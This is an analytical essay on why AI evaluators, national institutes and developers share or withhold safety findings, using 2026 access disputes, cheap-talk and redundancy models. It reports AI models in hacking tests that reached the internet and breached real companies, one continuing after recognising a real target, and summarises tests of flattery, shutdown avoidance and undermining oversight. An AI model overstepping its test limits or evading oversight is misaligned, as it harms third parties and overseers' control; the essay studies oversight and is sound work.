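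Adan and colleagues caution that money alone doesn't explain who ran the models, since Canada is a rich country, and that either institute may have chosen to specialise in languages. The records are also incomplete. The pilot's report names only its leads, which leaves seven of the 29 roles blank, and a report may omit work that a smaller participant did.

Nothing in the study suggests that Singapore or the UK hid results from the others. In the third exercise, human graders received the agents' full logs. But an institute that can't run a model has to ask the lead for another test if it finds something odd in the logs. It also has less to offer in return. Canada and Kenya could provide languages that the leads needed, but language skills may matter less when institutes are testing an unreleased model's hacking ability.

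### The dispute over model access in September 2026

Over the summer of 2026, the US government took more control over who could use American models. In June it temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month, two White House offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, citing CNBC, reported that by August the White House was deciding which organisations got the newest models from both companies, though it called the arrangement voluntary.

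Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and did not give it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on the Financial Times, says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The model came with relaxed safeguards and went only to approved partners. UK officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Anthropic did not answer ITPro's request for comment.

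The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne, who heads the Commons committee on business and trade, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. He added that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. According to Mint, an Indian newspaper that relayed the report, a senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies".

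In October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that he did not list all the models and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan was confident that testing would continue, but said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that access returned after 17 days.

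### What was withheld, and by whom

UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1, but CAISI could still have sent it test results on the model. There is no public account of whether it did, and none of these reports describes an American evaluator refusing to share its findings with the British. The results would have been useful, but UK AISI could not have checked them or tried its own methods without the model.

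For Mythos 5.1, the only decision on record is Anthropic's. Mint links it to the White House request, and the US official's claim of a standing policy makes that plausible. But Politico's report came more than three weeks after the launch and concerned later models. After the government restricted its models in June, Anthropic might also have limited Mythos 5.1 to Americans without a new request.

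Politico's sources say the government made a request about Opus 5.5 and the two OpenAI models. Neither company confirmed this to ITPro, so it is unclear how far they complied. UK AISI had tested Astra before its release, so the policy can't have been as strict as the official made it sound. US authorities may have finished with Astra early and then given UK AISI access.

A developer may have little choice when the White House makes a request, even though Executive Order 14409 describes sharing models with the US government as voluntary. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* points out that the White House asked OpenAI to stagger its release only two weeks after sending Anthropic an export control directive. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its foreign customers will hesitate to refuse such a request.

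US officials said they made the request so they could review the models and protect American systems before partners received them. This security argument is a good reason to let US testers go first when a model can find flaws in widely used software. It is weaker once they have finished, and it leaves out what British testers might find. OpenAI and Anthropic had already credited UK AISI with discovering several vulnerabilities in earlier models, so a delay could leave American users exposed too.

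The UK government replied that no country can tackle these risks alone and that it would keep working with the US. It had few alternatives because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, only new legislation could give UK AISI the power to demand a model.

Little here suggests rivalry between evaluators. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the US, and most of them do not compete with CAISI. A rule based on nationality fits those facts better than an attempt to deny UK AISI credit for discoveries. CAISI might still benefit if it examines models first, but none of the reports says it asked for the restriction.

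### Why national interests blur messages

An institute that cannot test a model itself has to rely on what others tell it, and even a friendly government's evaluator may have reasons to be vague.

Economists have studied this problem among bank supervisors. *Cooperation in international banking supervision*, by Holthausen and Rønde, models a bank that operates in two countries, each with a supervisor who cares only about welfare at home. The supervisors communicate through "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and that the recipient cannot verify. They cannot always make the best decision about closing the bank unless the two countries' interests match perfectly, but the outcome improves as those interests get closer.

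A simpler example with invented numbers shows why. A home evaluator has tested a model from its own country and knows how dangerous it is on a scale from 0 to 100. A foreign government knows only that every level is equally likely. It must choose a level of restriction on the same scale, and wants that level to equal the danger. The home government would prefer a restriction 10 points lower, because strict rules abroad would cost its developer sales. Each side wants the restriction to be as close as possible to its preferred level.

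If the foreign government believed exact numbers, the home evaluator could get the restriction its own government prefers by reporting a danger of 50 as 40. The foreign government expects this, so it doesn't trust exact numbers.

A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the home evaluator says only "low" or "high", and the foreign government responds with the middle of the range that the word covers. Let x be the level of danger at which the home evaluator switches from one word to the other. "Low" then leads to a restriction of x/2 and "high" to (x + 100)/2. At the switching point, the home evaluator must be indifferent between the two, so its preferred restriction, x − 10, has to lie halfway between them:

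x − 10 = x/2 + 25, which gives x = 70.

The home evaluator says "low" for any danger below 70, and the foreign government chooses a restriction of 35. Above 70, the evaluator says "high" and the government chooses a restriction of 85.

Suppose the danger is 40 and the home government wants a restriction of 30. An exact report, if believed, would lead the foreign government to set a restriction of 40, while a report of "low" leads it to set 35, so the home evaluator gains by being vague. This vagueness causes the foreign government to make mistakes in both directions. A model with a danger of 65 gets a restriction of only 35, and so does a nearly harmless model with a danger of 5. In the second case, the home evaluator would prefer to be precise, but it can't prove it is telling the truth.

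If the governments' preferences differ by b points instead of 10, the switching point is 50 + 2b. At a difference of 25 it reaches 100, and the foreign government learns nothing from the message. When the preferences are closer, the home evaluator can credibly use more categories, with three at a difference of 5 and five at a difference of 2.

In a later version of the paper, Rønde and Holthausen find that the supervisors in the banking model make the same two kinds of mistake, sometimes closing a bank that should stay open and sometimes sparing one that should close. The bank can make matters worse by spreading its investments across countries in a way that helps it escape closure. An AI developer might similarly show its riskiest model only to the institute whose government is least likely to object. A supranational bank supervisor can improve the closure decision even if it has no information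 of its own.

How much the interests of CAISI and UK AISI differ depends on the subject. Neither government wants a terrorist to get help with a pathogen, so a warning about that should be plain. They may disagree about whether an American model is safe enough for British hospitals, and the Americans then have a reason to play down its weaknesses. Officials who want to keep a model at home might instead exaggerate its danger when warning foreign governments, which would then discount their warnings. Either bias can arise even if the two evaluators aren't competing for credit.

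Unlike the supervisors in the cheap-talk model, AI evaluators can share evidence instead of only making claims. A foreign institute that receives full logs, or access to the AI model itself, can check the home evaluator's claim. UK AISI had that chance in the joint tests of 2024. When it has no access, an American summary is much closer to cheap talk. Once the AI model is on sale, British testers can try it themselves and may discover an earlier understatement. An evaluator that expects this has more reason to be accurate.

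In *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*, Beck, Silva Buston and Wagner collected data on supranational agreements on bank supervision, covering 4,278 pairs of countries from 1995 to 2013. Countries that had more to gain from cooperating were more likely to do so, began sooner and chose closer forms of cooperation. This fits the view that national interests drive cooperation, but the agreements don't show how frank the supervisors were with each other afterwards.

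### The EU AI Office and UK AISI

The EU AI Office and UK AISI both study the risks of advanced models, and most leading developers are based outside both the EU and the UK. The two bodies' interests should therefore be fairly close. However, the AI Office is a regulator that can fine developers, while UK AISI depends on their goodwill.

In a March 2025 brief about this pair, Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish four levels of engagement and suggest that the two bodies choose a level for each task.

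| Level | What it means | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Working on a problem together | Little sensitive information; an urgent task, or one too large for either body | Joint tests of models after release |
| Coordination | Each adapts its work to the other's | Compatible results matter, and the two have different strengths | Agreeing who tests which systems |
| Communication | Exchanging information without expecting the other to act on it | Both gain from shared knowledge, and little of it is sensitive | Passing on incident reports |
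| Separation | Working independently | Sensitive information, different priorities or too few staff | Tests that need secret data or special model access |

One of the brief's recommendations was joint testing once the AI Office had its technical staff. By July 2025, the office was running hacking tests with UK AISI in the network's third exercise. They used open models, so they didn't need developers' permission.

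Information about unreleased models is harder to share because the AI Office has regulatory powers. Suppose a developer lets UK AISI test a model early and the institute finds a serious weakness. If UK AISI told the AI Office and the office fined the company, other developers would have reason to stop cooperating with UK AISI. The institute may therefore withhold the finding from the AI Office, even if it would like to help and its contract allows disclosure. The brief mentions both the AI Office's regulatory role and UK AISI's access to companies' secrets, but doesn't work through this problem.

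The AI Office may also find it hard to share information with UK AISI, because Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Office to protect what it learns from companies, and UK AISI belongs to a government outside the EU.

Thurnherr and colleagues would keep the most sensitive tests separate, which protects developers' secrets but means the AI Office may hear of a danger only after the model is on sale. The office depends less on British help than it did in 2025, because it can now demand information from developers itself. Its powers also partly protect it from a dispute like the one in September, because a request from the White House would not release a company from its duties under EU law. Those powers probably would not cover a model that a company offers only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

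Politics can also limit what the UK shares with the EU. In February 2025, according to the brief, the UK and the US refused to sign the Paris AI summit statement, which many EU countries signed. A British government that wants to stay close to Washington might hesitate to give a European regulator evidence against an American company.

UK AISI can still share its methods. The brief singles out UK AISI's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as potentially useful to the AI Office. If UK AISI explained how to look for a weakness, without naming a company or giving a result, the office could use its own powers to check the models on the European market. UK AISI would first have to make sure the method was safe to pass on and did not reveal which model prompted it.

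## What developers and private evaluators tell one another

Developers and private evaluators have reasons for silence that national institutes don't, since the institutes don't sell AI models and lose little when a foreign colleague makes progress. A developer's testing team works for a company that competes for customers, and a private evaluator needs such a company's permission to test its models before release. Even so, the leading US developers have a standing agreement to share safety findings, and in 2025 two of them tested each other's models.

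### Why a company's own testers keep quiet

A public institute earns credit for discovering a dangerous flaw, but when a developer finds one in its own model, the flaw is a fault in its product, and its managers decide whom to tell.

Developers may keep quiet to protect commercial secrets about their next model. They may also fear for their reputation, or worry that a written warning could later be used in a lawsuit as evidence that they knew of the danger. For them, lost sales and legal costs replace lost credit in the earlier condition for sharing.

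Competition law is another obstacle because it restricts what competitors may arrange among themselves. If two developers discussed a danger and then both delayed a release, they could face questions about whether they had coordinated to limit competition. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, asked Congress for clear guidance on which security information companies may exchange under antitrust and export-control law. He also asked when information that companies volunteer to the government could become public.

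The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the large developers support, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It adds that companies will tell each other less if doing so obliges them to file a report with a regulator. The forum's members would benefit from light reporting duties, so the argument is partly self-interested. It is still plausible, because such a duty makes every warning more burdensome to give.

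### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In March 2025 all the forum's member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the firms' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year settling its scope and legal protections. It covers three subjects:

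- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards
- threats from people who try to steal or manipulate models
- dangerous capabilities, including help with biological or nuclear weapons, advanced hacking, and acting without human control.

The recipient may use what it learns only for nine agreed purposes, all concerning safety or security, such as better evaluations, stronger safeguards and preparation for incidents. A company can therefore train its model to resist a jailbreak that a competitor discovered, but may not use the same material simply to build a better product. The sender would find it hard to check whether the recipient complies.

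Less is known about how much the firms share. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, the firms had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had improved their models as a result. The forum also used the agreement to develop material on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. But the forum did not report how many exchanges took place or describe any particular case. Outsiders can't tell whether all six firms contribute or one supplies most of the material, or how long it takes for a finding to reach the other firms.

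Some earlier exchanges carried little risk for the company sharing its findings, because it was also making them public. The forum had arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on misuse.

The agreement leaves out non-members, including xAI, the government institutes and private evaluators. In February the forum planned to try sharing with other developers, and in May it said it was exploring sharing with governments. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) also describes a proposal to sort biology test results by whether they should be public, shared with trusted experts or kept private.

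AI developers have a shared interest in stopping "adversarial distillation", in which an outsider trains a model on the answers of a more powerful one, against the developer's terms. A blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share ways of detecting it. Sharing these methods protects the recipient's business without obviously taking customers from the sender, so it is weak evidence that the same companies would share a finding that hurt their own sales.

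### The cross-tests of 2025

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public, and each published its results on 27 August.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested whether the models would flatter users, report wrongdoing on their own initiative, try to avoid being shut down or help with misuse, and whether they could undermine safety tests and human oversight. The tests used simulated situations, with some safeguards outside the model switched off.

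No model appeared seriously misaligned, in the sense of pursuing aims badly at odds with its developer's. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic's models were more cautious, but they too flattered users and occasionally confirmed their delusions. All these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

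The arrangement is more instructive because it avoided several of the usual reasons for not sharing findings. The models were already on sale, so the testers could not reveal an upcoming release. Each company received an outside check in return for the one it provided. They published in parallel, so neither could take credit first and leave the other to respond. OpenAI also had less to fear from bad results because it could point to GPT-5, released in the meantime, which it said flattered users much less (OpenAI, 2025).

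Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other special access with looser filters for their joint tests. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access shortly afterwards in a dispute over its terms of use. Testing a model gives a competitor a close view of the product, and the model's owner can withdraw access at any time.

### When a reply is worth more than a lead

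Jeremy Stein's 2008 model of two competitors who take turns having ideas describes more exactly when such exchanges last. The first company has an idea that would lower its costs and decides whether to reveal it. If it does, the second has a probability p of improving on the idea. If it succeeds, it decides whether to pass the improvement back. They continue until one of them has nothing to add. The second company cannot have the next idea without hearing the previous one.

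Each idea saves b times as much as the one before, with b between 0 and 1. The companies have a fraction θ of their customers in common. Price competition for these customers leaves a company only the profit it gains from having lower costs than its competitor. Each company keeps everything it saves on the remaining customers.

Suppose a company has just had an idea that saves v per customer. It earns (1 − θ)v from its exclusive customers whether or not it shares the idea, so its decision to share depends only on the rest of its earnings.

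- By staying silent, it keeps its lead over the competitor, which is worth θv.
- By speaking, it gives up the lead but can expect to share in later ideas. These are worth pbv + (pb)²v + (pb)³v and so on, which adds up to v × pb / (1 − pb). It profits from them only on its exclusive customers.

The company therefore shares if

(1 − θ) × pb / (1 − pb) ≥ θ, which simplifies to pb ≥ θ.

For example, suppose p is 0.6, b is 0.9 and v is 1, so pb is 0.54. If the companies have 40 per cent of their customers in common, silence is worth 0.4 and speaking about 0.7. If they have 70 per cent in common, silence is worth 0.7 and speaking only about 0.35, so the conversation never begins. The comparison is the same at every stage, because the value of the lead and the value of the expected reply shrink at the same rate.

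In this model, sharing requires each company to need what the other knows, and repeated contact alone is not enough. If the second company would have had its ideas without the first company's help, sharing stops. The first company then gains nothing from honesty, and the second discovers a false or missing idea only when it is too late to respond.

In the model, once two companies have built up several ideas together, either would have to give a third company the whole collection in the hope of a single improvement. In Stein's example, with p at 0.5, b at 0.95 and an overlap of 10 per cent, a company shares a collection of up to six ideas but withholds a larger one. Rough ideas therefore spread more widely than the most valuable ones. If safety findings follow the same pattern, the forum's members would share general lessons with outsiders long before they shared their best work.

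Jailbreaks fit the model well. When one company shares a jailbreak, another may find a stronger version, which the first needs to know about because its own AI system may be vulnerable to it. The forum's list of permitted uses also helps, since it limits how far the recipient can use the information to gain a commercial advantage. Test methods also fit the model because a second team can often improve them and send them back.

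A finished result fits the model less well, because the recipient can use it without adding anything. The recipient of an accident warning is even less likely to reply, so p is close to zero and the model predicts that companies with customers in common will not share such warnings.

That prediction depends on the model's assumption that any information that helps a competitor costs the company sharing it money, which is often untrue of safety findings. A developer loses few customers when its warning stops a competitor's model from causing damage, and it may gain if an accident would have led to stricter rules for the whole industry. Because sharing such a finding gives up no lead, a company can do so even if it expects no information in return. The model also leaves out the possibility that a company may hide an accident to avoid public embarrassment, regardless of what competitors could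 learn from it.

### The test incidents of 2026

Between April and July 2026, several developers' models got onto the internet during hacking tests and entered the systems of real companies. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all had incidents in tests involving the same private evaluator, Irregular. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as calling Meta's case the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed Google's case had the same cause.

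| Developer | Event | Discovery | Notice to affected companies | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April 2026 | 24 July, in its own review | 27 July; it had reached two of the three by 30 July | 30 July, in its own post |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August, amid press reports |
| OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Given, date unclear | By 7 August |
| Google | May 2026 | End of July, from Irregular | Given to all three, date unclear | 18 September, after a newspaper asked |

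The OpenAI row concerns its incident with Irregular. An earlier, separate OpenAI case prompted much of what followed. On 21 July, the company disclosed that its models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this disclosure led it to examine its own tests. It began on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and identified three incidents the next day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic published its own announcement nine days after OpenAI's.

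This is the best example in the record of one developer's openness helping another. OpenAI's report showed Anthropic that the question was worth investigating, although Anthropic could not have learned from it what was wrong, because OpenAI's incident had a different cause.

#### Whether an earlier warning would have helped

Anthropic's first incidents happened in April and Google's in May. A warning in between might have protected the three companies that Google's model entered. But Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review, so an agreement to share findings would not have helped. They had the logs but had not read them closely enough to notice the connection.

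The companies had also failed to share a much simpler fact, which was whether the model had internet access. Anthropic wrongly told the model that it had none, "due to a misunderstanding" with Irregular. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how each expected the tests to run. Neither side gained from this, so carelessness explains it better than rivalry or secrecy.

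Once the fault was known, the companies quickly notified one another in private. Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it had notified the relevant developers by the end of the month. If Irregular first heard of the problem from Anthropic, the warning reached Google within four days. OpenAI also says that Irregular had communicated about related incidents at other developers.

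It is unclear whether Anthropic warned the others directly or whether anyone used the Frontier Model Forum's channel. All four developers belong to the forum, but its information-sharing agreement covers flaws in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities, and a contractor's open internet connection does not clearly fit any of these. Companies can agree to narrow terms more easily, but such terms can leave out urgent warnings.

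#### Google's seven weeks

Google made no public statement on the breaches for about seven weeks. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, says Google had told the three companies and federal authorities but saw no need to tell the public, because its model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company.

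Google's silence probably did not endanger the other developers, who had heard about the fault from Irregular or from Anthropic's post. But it left other evaluators without evidence about how models behaved. Anthropic reported that its oldest model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while its newest stopped, but warned against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. Google had three more, and a researcher studying whether newer models behave better would have wanted all six. Even in September, Google did not name the model involved and said only that it wasn't the company's latest.

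Fear of bad publicity is a more likely explanation for this delay than rivalry, because Google's competitors already knew of the fault and the people it left uninformed were mostly not competitors. Meta's experience shows why a company might fear publicity. Mann reported Meta's incident from unnamed sources in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Within days of Meta confirming it, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) had prepared a letter questioning the company's safeguards, its monitoring and its rules for testing models with reduced protection.

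Companies can also disclose incidents for competitive reasons. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report, but then listed how its own incidents differed, including that it had discovered them itself and that its newest model had stopped. A company that expects a story to come out has good reason to tell it first. Its first version may also be incomplete. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

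### What a shared contractor knows

Irregular worked for competing developers, so it could see that their separate accidents were instances of the same problem, which no client could have seen alone. A private evaluator with several clients can pass a warning between companies that would hesitate to contact each other.

A private evaluator also has to keep each client's trust. In early August, *Irregular Won’t Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* (Mercer, 2026) reported that Irregular would not say whether more developers were affected. Irregular later said it had already notified Google by then. A confidentiality clause may have prevented an answer, or Irregular may have preferred not to embarrass a client.

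Irregular eventually published a post about the incidents. The Record quoted a critic, Woodward, who complained that the post had no dates, no names of people responsible for the fixes and no way to check them: "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." Irregular has promised a paper on how to run such tests securely, which other evaluators could use straight away.

### Contracts and the contest for access

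Private evaluators, like government institutes, usually accept confidentiality terms before they see an unreleased model. The developer may also ask to review the report, delay it or remove details. A private evaluator is less able than a government institute to refuse, because a developer that dislikes its terms can hire another evaluator.

Suppose a developer wants the right to block any report for six months. One evaluator refuses and loses the work to another that accepts. The first evaluator then has no access, and the developer can still block the report. Evaluators can foresee this, so each has a reason to accept terms they all dislike.

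The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, addresses this problem with its AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access to the model and transparency. If enough respected evaluators insist on these conditions, a developer gains less by looking for one that sets no conditions. The standard can work only while developers want those evaluators' approval. It also does little to stop evaluators from competing for access beyond the minimum, which a reputation for discretion still helps them get.

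Developers tend to describe outside testing as an addition to their own. In the summary of its report on such assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that they can confirm safety claims, make the methods more independent and supply missing expertise, "where appropriate". These benefits go to the developer and to those who rely on its claims, and the summary lists none for a second evaluator that could use the result.

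Funding problems add to evaluators' dependence on developers. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that philanthropic funding for independent assessments is unpredictable and too small, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could start. An evaluator with money from the fund could more easily risk annoying a single developer. But it would still have to compete for grants, and might withhold its best findings until the next round of awards.

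Researchers who test public models without a contract are freer to talk, but they risk legal trouble if a developer objects to their methods. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that workshop participants called for "safe harbors" to protect good-faith testers from legal action. Without that protection, a researcher may hesitate to show a colleague how they obtained a result, even when no competitor is involved.

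### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic entered talks with METR, a private evaluator, about an independent review. METR was to receive all the transcripts and some access to the models, while the public would at first get one lightly redacted transcript. Other evaluators will benefit from this access only as far as METR's terms let it explain what it saw.

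In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to this and that Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could watch tests as they happen and read logs before anyone has decided which results to report. If an embedded evaluator had been checking connections in April, Irregular's clients might have learned of the fault three months sooner.

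Embedding evaluators inside a developer also makes sharing harder. An evaluator who works inside Anthropic will learn about unreleased models, customers and research plans, and the company will want strict promises of confidentiality in return. If a single organisation embeds staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI, each company may insist that the two teams not speak to each other. The terms would have to specify which warnings the teams may share and how fast, or the evaluators might know of a danger common to both companies and be unable to report it.

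On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on controlling their own AI work. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It includes xAI, which is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which are.

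Unlike an evaluator that studies one model, an auditor checks whether a company follows its own procedures, so it could notice that nobody had agreed with a contractor on internet access. But a company's auditor usually reports only to that company. Unless the six signatories allow their auditors to warn one another, an auditor that finds a fault in a shared contractor's tests may have to rely on its client to tell the other five.

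## What overlapping evaluators are good for

The main argument for letting mandates overlap is that another evaluator testing the same model may spot a mistake the first one missed. A faulty test can look sound to the people who ran it. Anthropic and its contractor Irregular overlooked an open internet connection in their hacking tests for about three months in 2026. However, overlap also creates rivals with a motive to withhold information from each other.

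### How much a second evaluator helps

Suppose two evaluators each miss a real danger with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not change the probability of a mistake by the other, both miss the danger with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

Two evaluators that use the same benchmark or the same automated grader will tend to make the same mistakes. Let q be each evaluator's chance of a miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Then

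P(both miss) = q² + ρ × q(1 − q).

With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. The second evaluator still helps, but only half as much as it would if the errors were independent.

A second evaluator also adds false alarms. If each evaluator wrongly calls a safe model dangerous with probability 0.1, and these errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. How much this matters depends on how the official who receives the findings handles conflicts between them.

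| When the official acts | Danger missed, independent errors | Danger missed, correlation 0.5 | False alarm, independent errors | False alarm, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only evaluator warns | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Either of two warns | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.145 |
| Both of two warn | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.055 |

An official who acts on any warning gains safety but may face many more false alarms. If 5 models in every 100 are dangerous, a second evaluator with independent errors catches 0.8 more of them on average and causes about 8.6 more false alarms, or roughly 11 for each additional dangerous model caught. That trade-off is reasonable if a false alarm means a week of further tests, but less so if it delays a useful model for months. The official could instead order another test whenever the evaluators disagree, which would happen with 32 per cent of dangerous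 models and 18 per cent of safe ones.

The official gets this benefit only if both evaluators pass on their findings. Suppose the evaluators' errors are independent, but the second evaluator passes on only half of its warnings. The official then misses a danger with probability 0.2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.12, the same as with a correlation of 0.5. If the second evaluator passes on nothing, the probability is 0.2 again, as if the government had paid for only one evaluation.

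Overlapping evaluators can be useful without telling each other anything, as long as they report to the same place. CAISI and the NSA could both report to the White House, for example. But CAISI and UK AISI advise different governments, so the developer may be the only one to hear from both.

### Landau's defence of duplication

In his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the public administration scholar Martin Landau defended duplication in government. The article opens with a pilot who landed an airliner safely despite rudder trouble because he could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau argued that an airliner is reliable and adaptable because it has more parts than it strictly needs.

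*Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the defence-procurement blog Acquisition Talk, connects this argument to the mathematician John von Neumann's work on electronic components. Engineers can go to great lengths to stop any single part from failing, or they can add spares, which is usually far cheaper. Governments tend instead to look for duplication to remove. The post's example is the budgeting system Robert McNamara introduced at the Pentagon, a way to find cases where the Navy and the Air Force were building similar aircraft and replace them with a single best design.

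Landau thought that such planners often act as if they know the best solution when they don't. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", nobody could detect an error. This argument probably applies to AI evaluation, because its methods are new and nobody knows which will detect the next danger.

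The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a similar objection to the June 2026 executive order. It argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it, which leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. This is a little overstated, since the NSA shares responsibility for the benchmark with two other departments. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that take no money from developers. However, these centres work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might find it easier to contradict a developer than to contradict the NSA.

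### Errors with a common cause

Backups protect against different things depending on how alike they are. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) distinguishes identical backups from ones that do the same job in different ways. Armies run several identical communication lines because a message only has to get through on one. The United States can deliver nuclear weapons by bomber, submarine or land-based missile, so a flaw in one system need not affect the other two.

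When two institutes run the same public benchmark with the same settings, comparing their scores will probably reveal a setting that one of them mistyped. But if the model saw the questions in training, both scores will be too high, and comparing them won't reveal the problem. An evaluator with secret knowledge of real attacks, or with graders who read Kiswahili, is more likely to notice what the others overlook.

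Blanken and Lepore also describe duplication that mainly serves the organisations involved. In the 1950s, the US Air Force and Army each developed a medium-range missile, and one general called the two "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet". A new evaluator could likewise exist because an agency wanted a larger budget. Officials should therefore ask what it would do differently before they count it as a safeguard.

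Evaluators that look separate may still depend on the same thing. In a 2004 article quoted by the blog Farnam Street, the political scientist Scott Sagan wrote about guards at nuclear sites that independence in design "is not necessarily independence in fact". For example, four AI developers with separate safety teams all had incidents in tests involving Irregular. Shared software such as UK AISI's Inspect creates a similar risk, although having many users also makes it more likely that someone finds a bug.

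### When a backup makes people work less

People may work less carefully when others are doing the same job, a problem that spare aircraft parts don't have. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models a team whose members each look for errors in a system. If they all miss an error, the system crashes and every member is punished. Each member weighs the expected punishment against the effort of looking carefully. As the team grows, a careless member is less likely to cause a crash, so everyone puts in less effort.

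Whether the team ends up more reliable depends on how the cost of accuracy rises. Suppose an evaluator working alone would choose a 0.2 chance of missing a danger, and the government then adds a second one just like it. Two simple cost patterns give different results in Cheng's model:

- If each halving of the chance of a miss takes the same amount of work, each evaluator lets its own chance rise to about 0.45. Both then miss the danger with probability 0.45², or about 0.2, so the second evaluator adds nothing.
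- If each halving takes twice as much work as the one before, each evaluator's chance rises only to about 0.34, and both miss the danger with probability of about 0.12. A small relaxation already saves a lot of effort, so neither relaxes very far.

With other cost patterns, a larger team can even do worse than a smaller one. But Cheng's team members gain only the avoidance of punishment from finding an error, whereas AI evaluators also earn credit.

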